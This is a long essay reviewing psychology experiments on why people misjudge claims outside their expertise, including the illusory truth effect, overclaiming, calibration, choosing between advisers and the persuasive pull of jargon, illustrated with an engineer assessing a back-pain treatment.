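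Brashier and Marsh's *Judging Truth* cites a meta-analysis of more than 50 studies that put the effect at 0.39 to 0.49 standard deviations, which is medium-sized by the usual conventions. It also cites unpublished work suggesting that the true effect is larger. Most experimenters warn people that some of the statements will be false, and leaving out the warning doubled the effect.

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made statements more believable even when they contradicted facts people knew. Someone who knows that the cheetah is the fastest land animal can still become more willing to accept that the leopard is. Before this study, researchers had assumed for years that repetition worked only on claims people couldn't judge.

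Fazio and colleagues also used two mathematical models to ask how knowledge and fluency combine. In one model, people search their memory first and fall back on fluency only if they find nothing. In the other, fluency can settle the answer before they search. For a false statement, the chance that someone calls it true is:

Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

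K is the chance of retrieving the relevant knowledge, F is the chance that fluency decides the answer, and G is the chance that a guess is "true". Suppose a specialist has a K of 0.9 and a G of 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. If the specialist draws on knowledge before fluency, the chance of accepting a falsehood rises from 5.5% to 6.5%. If fluency comes first, it rises from 14.5% to 33.5%. Repetition is therefore much more likely to mislead an expert under the second model.

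The 2015 data fitted the fluency-first model better, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes that result. The researchers found a technical flaw in the original knowledge-first model, which could fit the data equally well with different combinations of values. They fixed this and also allowed knowledge to be harder to retrieve when a statement was false, since "the fastest animal is the leopard" is a poor reminder of cheetahs. With these changes, neither model fitted the existing data clearly better. Two new experiments with 324 people, designed to tell the models apart, strongly favoured the knowledge-first model.

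So firm knowledge probably protects people from repetition better than the 2015 title suggests. But these studies sorted statements by how widely people know the facts, or tested whether each participant knew them. They did not recruit specialists, and recognising a cheetah in a quiz is very different from having worked on a subject for twenty years.

People can also reduce the effect simply by judging whether a statement is true when they first see it. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh had some people first rate how interesting each statement was, the usual procedure, and others rate how true it was. Everyone then judged the truth of these statements and new ones. The table gives the results for 99 students in one of the experiments.

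| First task | What the false statement contradicted | New statements called true | Repeated statements called true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate interest | A well-known fact | 46% | 56% |
| Rate interest | An obscure fact | 55% | 67% |
| Rate truth | A well-known fact | 46% | 43% |
| Rate truth | An obscure fact | 51% | 56% |

When students first rated whether a statement was true, repetition did not increase their belief in it, provided it contradicted a well-known fact. Repetition still increased belief in statements that contradicted obscure facts. The difference between well-known and obscure facts was not statistically reliable in this experiment, in which the researchers only estimated what the students knew. It was reliable in two follow-ups in which they tested each student's knowledge directly, one of them with a two-day gap between the first and second ratings. In those follow-ups,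 the early truth rating did not reduce the effect of repetition for facts the students didn't know.

Asking "is this true?" on first hearing a claim therefore helps people most with subjects they already know, where they have less need of help. An engineer can check a claim about concrete against their own knowledge. Asking the same question about a spinal treatment doesn't protect them, and hearing the claim again will still make it more believable.

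### Whether problem-solving skill carries over

Experts outside their field often know few of the relevant facts, but they may hope that their trained way of thinking will make up for this. In 1983, the psychologist James Voss and his colleagues tested this idea by asking people to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to raise crop productivity, which had been low for several years. The participants included political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, academic chemists and students.

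Before proposing a solution, the specialists spent much of their time working out why productivity was low and what earlier governments had tried. Students tended to go straight to solutions, often with a separate fix for each cause they could think of. The chemists reasoned at about the same level as the students, despite years of practice at solving scientific problems.

The chemists' result challenges the idea of a general scientific method of thought, but they may have had a good general approach and no facts to apply it to. Someone who knows nothing about Soviet farm policy can't describe its history or foresee who would resist a reform. The study therefore can't separate missing skill from missing facts, though the practical result is much the same for someone outside their field.

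Experiments with literary experts had similar results. Compared with novices, the experts recalled the gist of literary texts better, found more interpretations and discussed a wider range of features. They had no such advantage with a scientific text. Their skill in close reading seems to have depended on the kind of text, even though it sounds like a general ability.

Researchers have found that experts' skills carry over more to unfamiliar problems within or near their own field. These experts seem to have learned moderately general strategies that they can apply to new cases. Critics have objected that the new tasks were too similar to the experts' usual work, so familiar features could have prompted them to use the right strategy. If so, the studies support the philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson's point about neighbouring fields, but they give little reason to think that an engineer's expertise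 would help when reading about medicine.

Perceptual skill may transfer more widely. *Specific Visual Expertise Reduces Susceptibility to Visual Illusions* (2025) compared radiologists and radiographers with members of the public, and the medical staff were less easily fooled by visual illusions. But these professionals practise picking out critical details in images every day, and that visual skill doesn't help them judge a persuasive argument.

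### Judges on law and on climate change

Political loyalty, unlike trivia questions, gives people a reason to prefer one answer. The legal scholar Dan Kahan uses the term identity-protective cognition for the tendency to assess evidence to fit the views of one's own group. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked whether professional training guards against this tendency. They recruited 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

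Everyone worked on problems about how to interpret a statute. The researchers kept the legal question the same and changed details that should not have affected the answer. In one problem, a law officer had passed confidential information to a family-counselling centre, which supported abortion rights in one version and opposed abortion in the other. The researchers also sorted people by cultural values into groups that included egalitarian individualists, who favour equality and personal freedom, and hierarchical communitarians, who favour traditional authority and the claims of the community.

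Kahan and colleagues report that members of the public gave different answers depending on the politics of the case. When the centre supported abortion rights, 52% of egalitarian individualists and 53% of hierarchical communitarians thought the officer had broken the law. When the centre opposed abortion, the groups differed more, and 60% of egalitarian individualists thought the officer had broken the law. The difference between the groups was larger on another problem in the study.

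Neither the judges' nor the lawyers' answers to these legal problems varied with their values. Yet the judges were divided over climate change and marijuana legalisation along the same cultural lines as the public. Law students were only slightly less biased on the legal problems than people with no legal training. This suggests that protection against bias comes with long practice, although people who stay in the profession may also differ from those who leave it.

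The same judges showed the bias on questions about climate change but not on legal problems, which is some of the best evidence that professional judgement protects people only inside their field. But the legal problems supplied facts and a rule to apply, while the climate questions asked for opinions that the judges might have held for years. A fairer comparison would give judges new climate data to interpret. The legal problems also had no agreed right answer, so the study shows that the judges were consistent, not necessarily that they were correct. And interpreting a statute is a different task from assessing the scientific evidence that also comes before a court.

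### Skill in the service of a preferred answer

Technical skill could do more than fail to help. It could give people better tools for defending what they already believe. Kahan tested this with Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic, in an experiment that gave 1,111 American adults a short table of results to interpret. In one version, the results came from a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
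|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The participants saw the four counts but not the percentages. Many people notice that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works. Comparing the proportions shows that patients did better without the cream. People who scored well on a test of numeracy (skill with numbers) were more likely to answer correctly.

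Other participants were told that the same numbers showed how banning concealed handguns affected crime. Liberals did better when the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives did better when the correct answer was that crime rose. This political gap was widest among the most numerate participants. The researchers proposed that numerate people accepted the easy answer when they liked it and did the harder calculation when they didn't.

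Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, had reported a similar pattern with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a measure of analytical thinking. Participants took the test, and some then read that people on one side of the climate debate scored higher on it. They considered the test a better measure of open-mindedness when they read that their own side scored higher, and this tendency was strongest among high scorers. Kahan found no sign that conservatives were less reflective than liberals or more prone to motivated reasoning.

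Attempts to repeat the numeracy experiment have supported only part of its findings. Paul Connor and colleagues gave 746 people in Western Europe similar tables about immigration. People again read the data in line with their politics, but the more numerate were no more polarised than the rest. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative sample of Americans.

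We can therefore be fairly confident that people check unwelcome data more carefully than welcome data, but the further claim that skill makes the problem worse looks doubtful. The uneven checking also has a more innocent interpretation. Someone with good reason to think a policy works should be surprised by a table showing the opposite, and it is sensible to look twice at a surprising result. An engineer would do the same if told that a bridge got stronger as it rusted. It is hard to tell from the experiments whether people check for this reason or to protect their politics.

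The participants were also members of the public whom the researchers sorted with a short test, not statisticians or scientists. An engineer who has paid for the back-pain treatment might well use mathematical skill to explain away a disappointing trial, but these experiments don't measure how likely that is.

### Education and judging the news

The largest body of data on who falls for false claims comes from studies of news headlines. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump et al., 2024) pooled the original data from 31 experiments run in the United States between 2006 and 2023. In these experiments, 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about whether headlines on subjects such as politics and health were true. Because the researchers had the individual answers, they could measure people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones (discrimination) separately from their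 general tendency to call headlines true or false (response bias).

People with more education were just as likely to fall for misinformation as people with less, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where the researchers work. People who scored higher on analytical thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and were also somewhat more likely to call a headline false. Older people were better than younger people at telling true headlines from false ones, and Democrats were better than Republicans.

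People were also more inclined to call a headline true if it seemed familiar, as the experiments on repetition would predict, or if it suited their politics. According to the findings released through Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, the political effect was stronger among people with higher analytical skills, even though they were better overall at telling true headlines from false ones.

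That finding gives some support to Kahan's view, despite the failed replications on numeracy. Both sets of results could be right, because analytical thinking and numeracy are different abilities, and accepting a congenial headline is a different task from misreading a table. But the meta-analysis reports only associations. People who score well on thinking tests may also follow politics more closely, for example, which could give them more reasons to believe their own side's headlines. The familiarity result has a similar weakness, because it relies on people's own reports of which headlines they recognised, and some may have said they recognised a headline because they already believed it.

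Pennycook and Rand, in *The Psychology of Fake News*, give politics a smaller role. In the studies they review, people are more likely to believe headlines that suit their side, but they are also better at telling true from false among those headlines. Pennycook and Rand link poor discernment to a lack of careful reasoning and relevant knowledge, and to reliance on cues such as familiarity.

A measure of education doesn't capture whether someone has relevant knowledge. The researchers compared people by how much education they had completed, so a historian and a virologist with doctorates would count as equally educated when they judged a headline about vaccines. If the virologist did much better and other highly educated people did no better than average, the overall result could still show no benefit from education. The biology and history students are a small-scale example. Both groups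 were in graduate school, and which group was easier to fool depended on the subject of the question.

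## Experiments on recognising the limits of one's knowledge

An engineer has reason to consult somebody who knows more only if they realise that a question lies beyond their own knowledge. Psychologists have tested how well people notice what they don't know, both in subjects they have mastered and in subjects where they only feel well informed.

### Claiming to know things that do not exist

To catch people exaggerating their knowledge, researchers would normally have to find out what each person knows. The overclaiming method gets round this by asking about things that nobody can know:

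1. Participants rate how much they know about a field in general, such as personal finance.
2. They rate their knowledge of specific terms from that field, for example on a scale from 1 ("never heard of it") to 7 ("very knowledgeable").
3. Most of the terms are real, but the researchers have invented a few of them.
4. The researchers check whether people who rated themselves highly in the first step claim more knowledge of the invented terms.

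In signal detection terms, claiming to know a real term is a hit and claiming to know an invented one is a false alarm.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, tested whether people claim to know about things that don't exist. In the first of a series of experiments, they asked 100 people about 15 finance terms. Most were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity", but three were invented: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The Irish Times' *Your Money* reports that 93% of participants claimed some knowledge of at least one invented term. People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of these terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

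The second study looked at several fields because some people might overclaim about everything. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about biology overclaimed specifically in biology. *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) reports that the link held after the researchers allowed for people's confidence in their general knowledge. On this evidence, an engineer's confidence about bridges shouldn't make them claim to recognise an invented spinal disorder. They would have to believe they knew about medicine too, perhaps after years of reading about their own back pain.

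In the third study, the researchers warned some participants that the list would contain made-up terms, which gave anyone who was bluffing a reason to stop. People who felt they were experts still claimed to know terms such as "meta-toxins" and "bio-sexual" more often than others did, so they probably weren't just trying to look good. Scientific American's *You Don't Know as Much as You Think* reports that the warning reduced overclaiming overall. But Fradera writes that people became more willing to answer "never heard of it" for terms in general, which sounds more like a change in response bias than a better ability to tell real terms from made-up ones.

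The last study tested whether feeling knowledgeable causes overclaiming. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, the researchers randomly gave people an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of geography higher than the other groups did. They were then more likely to claim to know invented places such as Cashmere, Oregon, although all three groups recognised real ones such as Philadelphia. An easy quiz teaches people very little, so feeling knowledgeable probably misled them.

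Claiming to have heard of an invented town is very different from believing a false claim that matters, but there is some evidence that the two are connected. *Effect of asking questions and providing knowledge on attitudes toward organic foods* cites research in which people who overestimated their knowledge were more likely to judge fake news to be accurate. One plausible reason is that people don't ask about words they think they recognise. An engineer who finds an invented diagnosis vaguely familiar may never ask the persuader what it means, though that is among the most useful questions an outsider can ask.

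### Feeling expert and being expert

Accounts of the 2015 experiments, including Fradera's, often treated overclaiming as a weakness of experts. The Irish Times reported that genuine knowledge of finance also went with more overclaiming. The researchers, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, have since corrected this picture in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024). In an internal meta-analysis of 17 of their own studies, they found that the more people actually knew about a topic, the less they overclaimed. Comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology supported this finding, as did an experiment that manipulated expertise.

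Feeling like an expert still made people more likely to claim knowledge they didn't have. Real expertise gave what the researchers call "a modest protection" against this, and the protection was strongest among people who felt like experts.

Both findings can be true because people who know a lot usually also feel knowledgeable. The table gives invented figures for the share of 100 experts and of 100 non-experts who claim to know a made-up term.

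| Invented group | Those who feel expert | Those who don't | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real experts | 30% (80 people) | 18% (20 people) | 28% |
| Non-experts | 40% (20 people) | 20% (80 people) | 24% |

In both middle columns, the real experts overclaim less than the non-experts. Experts still overclaim more as a group, because most of them feel expert and most non-experts don't. A researcher who compared only the group totals would wrongly conclude that knowledge makes people overclaim more. The people most at risk are non-experts who feel expert, such as an engineer who has read a lot about back pain online.

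Atir and colleagues also found that knowledgeable people judged their own knowledge more automatically, while less knowledgeable people deliberated more. The researchers suggest that deliberating may have led some of them to find an invented term familiar. If so, telling outsiders to think harder about whether they know a term could backfire.

Dunning made a stronger claim for real expertise in a public talk and discussion, transcribed in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026). He said that undergraduates preparing for medical school claim to recognise made-up diseases, but doctors don't. The pooled studies are better evidence than a remark made in conversation, and they support only the more modest claim.

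Dunning also described unfinished research on science headlines. One group saw statements such as "Pure alcohol contains more calories than fat", and another group saw the reverse. If 70% of the first group accept a statement, only 30% of the second should accept its opposite, so the average should be 50%. It was usually well above that, which means people leaned towards calling things true. People who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true headlines, but Dunning said their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. An engineer listening to a medical sales pitch needs that ability, which appears to come from knowing the subject.

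### Familiar words and first courses

People also judge whether they know a term by the other terms around it. OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of a journal on organisational behaviour, summarises seven studies by Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning. People were more likely to claim knowledge of an invented finance term, such as "reversed index", when it appeared among well-known terms like "bond" and "debt" than among obscure ones like "hurdle rate". Recognising the well-known terms led them to infer that they knew about finance, and therefore that they knew the invented term.

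A persuader could produce the same effect, deliberately or not. If a pitch for a back-pain treatment begins by discussing load and compression, an engineer may already feel familiar with the subject when the pitch turns to medical terms. However, the studies tested lists of words, and nobody was trying to sell the participants anything.

In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning (2025) found that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more familiarity with invented finance terms than students in a comparison class. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even when offered incentives. Atir and Dunning found a similar result for a class on psychology and law. In his talk, Dunning said that 83% of those students claimed some knowledge of concepts the researchers had made up. The students still overclaimed more than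 the comparison class two years later.

Laurie Patton, who interviewed Dunning after the talk, suggested a more charitable reading. She knows many Sanskrit words but also knows there are many more, so if someone tells her a word exists, it seems reasonable to answer that it might. Students who have just finished a course likewise have some reason to expect that its terms are real. Dunning agreed that such cases are interesting. The explanation accounts for mild claims of familiarity, but not for students who thought they could answer questions about the terms.

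Students who choose finance classes may differ from those who don't, so Atir and Dunning ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned people to introductory training on GPS or on another topic. The GPS group claimed to know more invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the training hadn't covered, even after the researchers accounted for test performance.

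Atir and Dunning's two reasons are that training makes people feel more expert and that it gives them a rough framework into which they can fit a plausible but wrong meaning. Someone who has just learned that GPS receivers compare the timing of satellite signals could easily think of a meaning for a made-up phrase about timing. *Overconfidence among beginners* similarly traces a surge in beginners' confidence to "exuberant and error-filled theorizing" after their first few attempts at a task. Their confidence then levelled off for a while as later attempts challenged those theories.

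If a first course raises confidence faster than expertise, these results are consistent with the finding that real knowledge protects people. In the invented table, such a course would move some non-experts from the group in which 20% overclaim to the group in which 40% do. An engineer who reads one good book about spinal medicine may know more afterwards but be worse at noticing what the book left out.

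### Familiarity borrowed from real knowledge

Atir and colleagues suspected that overclaiming comes from a "feeling of knowing", a general sense of having met something before. People rely on this feeling when they have no definite memory to consult. Fradera explains that the invented terms "meta-toxin" and "retroplex" sound familiar to a person who knows some biology because they share parts with real words such as "metabolic" and "retrograde".

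Memory experiments had already found something similar. For *The Dark Side of Expertise* (2007), Castel, McCabe and colleagues gave 40 American undergraduates a list of 11 animals to study, such as dolphins, broncos and bears, all of which were also names of professional football teams. The researchers deliberately left out eagles, panthers and cardinals, which are team names too. The students also studied a list of body parts. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, they wrote down every word they could remember from each list.

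The researchers then divided the students by their scores on a 30-question football quiz. Those who knew more about football remembered more of the animals, but they also falsely remembered more of the three that had never appeared. The two groups did equally well on body parts, so the football fans didn't simply have better or worse memories. Their knowledge of the league probably helped them recall the teams and also brought the missing ones to mind.

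The "experts" here were only 20 students who had answered at least 18 of 30 questions correctly. Castel and colleagues cite comparable findings with baseball experts and business students, which makes the result more credible. They also cite research in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses than interns but were worse at recalling the exact information they had used.

Expertise can therefore create false familiarity and also help people detect it. The Eagles are a real team, so a football fan had a good reason to think of them. "Annualized credit" is an invented term, and someone who knows finance well enough might notice that they have never learned it. This could explain why experts form more false memories of real things but claim to know fewer invented ones. It also suggests a risk within the engineer's own field. After a presentation about a new bridge design, an engineer might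 remember hearing about a standard safety test that the speaker had left out.

### Judging what one has understood

If people stop checking once a matter feels clear, as Nguyen argues, it matters how well they judge their own understanding. Psychologists study this by comparing readers' confidence with their test results. *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025) defines calibration as the relationship between people's confidence in their knowledge and the knowledge they can demonstrate.

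For years, the standard finding was that experts are poor at recognising the limits of their knowledge in their own field. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein (1987) asked students of physics and music theory to read 16 texts from both subjects. The students rated their confidence that they could judge inferences from each text, then took a test. The more training students had in a field, the less closely their confidence tracked their results in it. Glenberg and Epstein suggested that students were classifying themselves, for example as physics people, instead of judging how well they had understood each text. In a later paper, *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension*, Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1987) also concluded that readers tend to assess their familiarity with the general subject.

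More than a hundred works cited Glenberg and Epstein's finding about experts, but it rested on weak statistics. Jee, Wiley and Griffin (2006), in *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension*, re-examined the original equations. Each extra physics course lowered a student's predicted calibration by 0.117 on physics texts and raised it by 0.012 on music texts. Music courses had no comparable effect. Glenberg and Epstein had shown that the two physics-course effects differed from each other, but not that the drop on physics texts differed from zero. Each text also had only one true-or-false question, so luck played a large part in the scores.

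Jee and colleagues ran a modified version about baseball, which people can know well without being especially good readers. The 98 students in their analysis read five texts on topics such as curve balls and corked bats. For each text, the students predicted how many of five questions they would answer correctly. They later took the tests and a 45-question baseball quiz.

Such predictions can be accurate in two ways. Relative accuracy is the ability to tell which texts one has understood better, and absolute accuracy is how close the predictions come to the scores. Someone who predicts 1, 2 and 3 correct answers on three texts and then gets 3, 4 and 5 has perfect relative accuracy but underestimates each score by two.

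Baseball knowledge had almost no relationship with relative accuracy. The correlation was −0.08, which could easily be chance. Knowledge was associated with better absolute accuracy, with a correlation of 0.25. Students who knew more expected to score higher, and they did.

This removes most of the support for the idea that expertise makes people worse judges of their own understanding. It doesn't show that experts are good judges, since most of the students knew little or a moderate amount about baseball. Readers across the whole sample, including the knowledgeable ones, were also bad at telling which texts they had understood best.

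Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, tested experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident overall, but they were at least as confident in their wrong answers as non-experts were in theirs. The John Templeton Foundation's *the overconfidence game* attributes the experts' overall advantage to getting more answers right.

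In an invented example, an expert answers 80% of questions correctly, with 90% confidence in the right answers and 75% in the wrong ones. The expert's average confidence is 87%, only 7 points above their accuracy. A non-expert answers 50% correctly, with 75% confidence when right and 70% when wrong. Their average confidence is 72.5%, which is 22.5 points too high. The expert looks much better calibrated but is slightly more confident when wrong. An engineer with a mistaken belief about steel may therefore feel no doubt that would alert them to the error.

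Warning people about overconfidence doesn't seem to help much. In an experiment in *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue*, people studied facts about various topics and predicted how many they would recall. They were most overconfident about the topics they thought they knew best, and a warning against relying on familiarity made no difference. Testing works better. Glenberg and colleagues found that readers' confidence matched their performance more closely when they first took a pretest with feedback.

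Trying to explain something can also test how well a person understands it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood things such as zips and can openers. After writing out step by step how some of them worked, people lowered their ratings. Other researchers have since found the same overestimation in experts. An engineer could try this with the back-pain treatment, but explaining how it works may not expose a gap in understanding, because the engineer may be able to repeat the speaker's explanation perfectly. Trying to explain how the researchers chose their patients, and why that made the comparison fair, would be more likely to expose one.

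### Choosing an adviser

People who discover a gap in their knowledge or skills may not seek help. Dunning described a study in which business students received feedback on a test of emotional intelligence and could then buy a self-improvement book at half price. Among the top quarter of scorers, 64% wanted the book, compared with 20% of the bottom quarter. Those who do seek advice still have to choose an adviser, which is Goldman's novice problem.

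In *'Identify the Expert'*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023) tested whether 600 people in England and Wales could tell which of two computerised advisers was the expert. Each person answered ten two-option economics questions and, after each one, saw both advisers' answers. The "Expert" always gave the answer that academic economists agreed on. The "Populist" gave whichever answer had been more popular among 120 members of the public, and was right on four of the ten questions. Participants knew how both advisers worked but not which was which. They then chose one to answer the questions for them, earning £3.15 if they chose the Expert and £1.05 if they chose the Populist.

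The researchers divided participants into three groups of 200 and showed each group different information before they chose. The last column leaves out cases in which both advisers had agreed equally often with the answers shown.

| What participants saw | Chose the Expert | Chose the adviser who agreed more with the answers on display |
|---|---|---|
| Their own answers | 32.5% | 84.9% |
| Their own answers and score | 42% | 62.6% |
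| Another person's answers and score | 34% | 68% |

Guessing would have identified the Expert half the time. The second and third groups should have done much better, because the Expert was always right. Someone who scored 4 out of 10 must have agreed with the Expert exactly four times, so the adviser with four matches was the Expert unless both had four. Most people missed this. Learning their own score helped people somewhat, which suggests that overconfidence was part of the problem. Judging another person's answers didn't help further, so reluctance to admit a mistake was probably not the main obstacle.

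In the first group, careful reasoning would have led only 57 of the 200 people to the Expert. The researchers found this by calculating which adviser each person should have chosen, given how confident that person was in each answer. Across all three groups, 46% of participants were more confident on average in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so reasoning well from their confidence would lead them to the wrong adviser. Participants with more education were no better at finding the Expert. People who knew the subject did better, and 80% to 100% of those with at least eight correct answers chose correctly.

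Simple arithmetic explains why agreement misleads people who know little. Let *p* be the chance that a person answers a yes-or-no question correctly and *a* the chance that an adviser does. If they answer independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

Suppose the person is right 40% of the time. They will agree with a 90%-accurate adviser on 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of questions, and with a 40%-accurate adviser on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52%. Choosing by agreement therefore favours the worse adviser, as the table's first row shows.

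| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with the 90% adviser | Agreement with the 40% adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 48% |
| 90% | 82% | 42% |

The rule starts to work once the person is right more than half the time. Luck also matters when there are only ten questions. The person who is right 40% of the time would agree more often with the worse adviser in a little under 60% of such tests, and with the better adviser in about a quarter.

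The participants faced a harder problem than this, because the Populist's mistakes were not independent of theirs. People in the first group answered 5.2 questions correctly on average, so they agreed with the Expert 5.2 times. But the published answers imply that they agreed with the Populist about 6.9 times, because the Populist made the most common mistakes. An adviser who repeats what most people already believe can therefore win over even people who do slightly better than chance.

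Alysandratos and colleagues suggest that people who know little about a technical subject should admit it and choose the adviser they disagree with. That advice suits this experiment but would be risky as a general rule. On yes-or-no questions, someone who is right 40% of the time does worse than chance, usually because their intuition is misleading them. Economics may have many questions that mislead people in this way. With five possible answers, 40% is well above chance. If wrong answers are spread evenly, that person would agree with the 90% adviser on 37.5% of questions and with the 40% adviser on only 25%, so agreement would be a sign of the better adviser.

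To use either rule, the engineer would need to know whether their medical intuitions are better or worse than chance. If those intuitions are right only half the time on yes-or-no questions, whether they agree with a claim is no evidence of whether it is true.

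## Experiments on jargon, equations, length and credentials

People who can't test a claim, and whose intuitions don't tell them which adviser to trust, can still notice cues such as technical terms, an equation, the length of an explanation or the speaker's doctorate. According to the two-route account of persuasion, these cues should most influence people who can't evaluate the content. Psychologists have tested this by adding a cue to a message and keeping the rest the same.

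### Jargon and gaps in an explanation

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine online experiments with 6,698 people. One question was why food waste in landfills increases greenhouse gas emissions. A circular explanation was that the waste undergoes chemical changes that produce greenhouse gases, which only restates the claim. A version with jargon called these changes "hydrolysis and acidogenesis". A complete explanation described how microorganisms turn the waste into acids, which bacteria then turn into methane where there is no oxygen.

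Three of the experiments, with more than 730 people each, compared circular, partial and complete explanations of unfamiliar phenomena, such as the light that some sweets give off when crushed. Cruz and Lombrozo either added jargon to the plain text or replaced plain words with jargon, which kept the length about the same. Participants rated how satisfying and comprehensible each explanation was from 1 to 7.

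| Explanation | Satisfaction with plain text | Change in satisfaction: jargon added | Change in satisfaction: jargon replacing plain words | Change in comprehensibility: jargon added | Change in comprehensibility: jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.8 | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Partial | 3.9 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | 4.4 | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

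Changes of 0.10 or less could easily be due to chance, so jargon made an explanation more satisfying only when the explanation was circular. People also understood circular explanations less well when jargon replaced plain words.

Adding jargon to circular explanations raised readers' satisfaction with them by a little over a third of a standard deviation. This closed about two fifths of the gap in ratings between circular explanations and complete ones in plain words. Circular explanations with jargon were still rated below the middle of the scale on average.

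Cruz and Lombrozo think this happens because readers notice that a circular explanation has a gap and assume that the technical term fills it. In later experiments, people reported fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this accounted for more than half of the extra satisfaction. People still found the explanation more satisfying than the plain version when "hydrolysis" was replaced with the meaningless word "dryholysis". The effect also appeared when the explanations looked like social media posts and each person saw only one version, so it doesn't depend on comparing the two.

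Jargon made the writer seem more expert whether the explanation was complete or circular, but it made only the circular explanations more satisfying. An impression of expertise can't explain that difference by itself.

An engineer who hears that a back-pain treatment works "by modulating nociceptive signalling" has learned little more than that it changes pain signals. But the phrase sounds like an explanation of the mechanism, and someone in the room presumably knows what it means. The engineer may be satisfied without finding anything clear, so Nguyen's feeling of clarity doesn't describe this case well. Cruz and Lombrozo did not recruit experts from other fields, who might be more suspicious of such phrases than the public. They might also be less suspicious, because an unfamiliar term in engineering usually stands for something a specialist could explain.

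Cruz and Lombrozo point out that trusting the term isn't necessarily irrational. Jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true, which is what an outsider should do. Finding an explanation satisfying is only a step towards believing it, and the experiments didn't test whether jargon affected decisions, such as whether to pay for a treatment.

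### Asking people to explain it themselves

If jargon works by hiding a gap in an explanation, making people look for the gap should weaken its effect. Cruz and Lombrozo tested this in two ways. In one experiment, people rated an explanation, tried to answer a follow-up question that only the complete version would have prepared them for, and then rated the explanation again. Jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by about 0.95 points before the question and about 0.55 points after it.

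In the other experiment, 512 people rated two circular explanations, one with jargon. They then wrote their own explanation of each phenomenon and rated the originals again. The advantage of jargon fell from about 1.1 points to about 0.5. Ratings of the plain explanation rose slightly, so the exercise didn't simply make people harsher raters.

Writing also changed how people saw their own ability. Those who had read jargon expected others to think better of their explanations, although most never used the jargon. In a subsample of 374 people, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any technical terms. Among people who left the terms out, predictions made before writing barely correlated with the ratings their explanations received (0.06). After writing, the correlation was 0.16, which is still weak.

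People who repeated the technical terms kept more of their confidence, and another 421 readers rated their explanations almost a point higher than those of people who had never seen the jargon. Somebody with a good memory for terms can therefore pass this test without understanding the explanation, and may then impress the next listener. The follow-up question works better here because answering it requires something the original explanation left out. An engineer would learn more by asking the speaker how changing the signals would help a patient whose pain comes from a damaged disc than by reciting the phrase.

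### Neuroscience added to psychology

Some of the best-known work on jargon concerns neuroscience. In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or a circular explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to overestimate how many other people know a fact we know ourselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, and the circular one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, a detail that explained nothing further.

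*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes how Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made circular explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts, who thought less of good explanations that included it. The result for the class is tentative because it had only 22 students, but it fits the evidence that a first course can raise confidence before it gives much protection.

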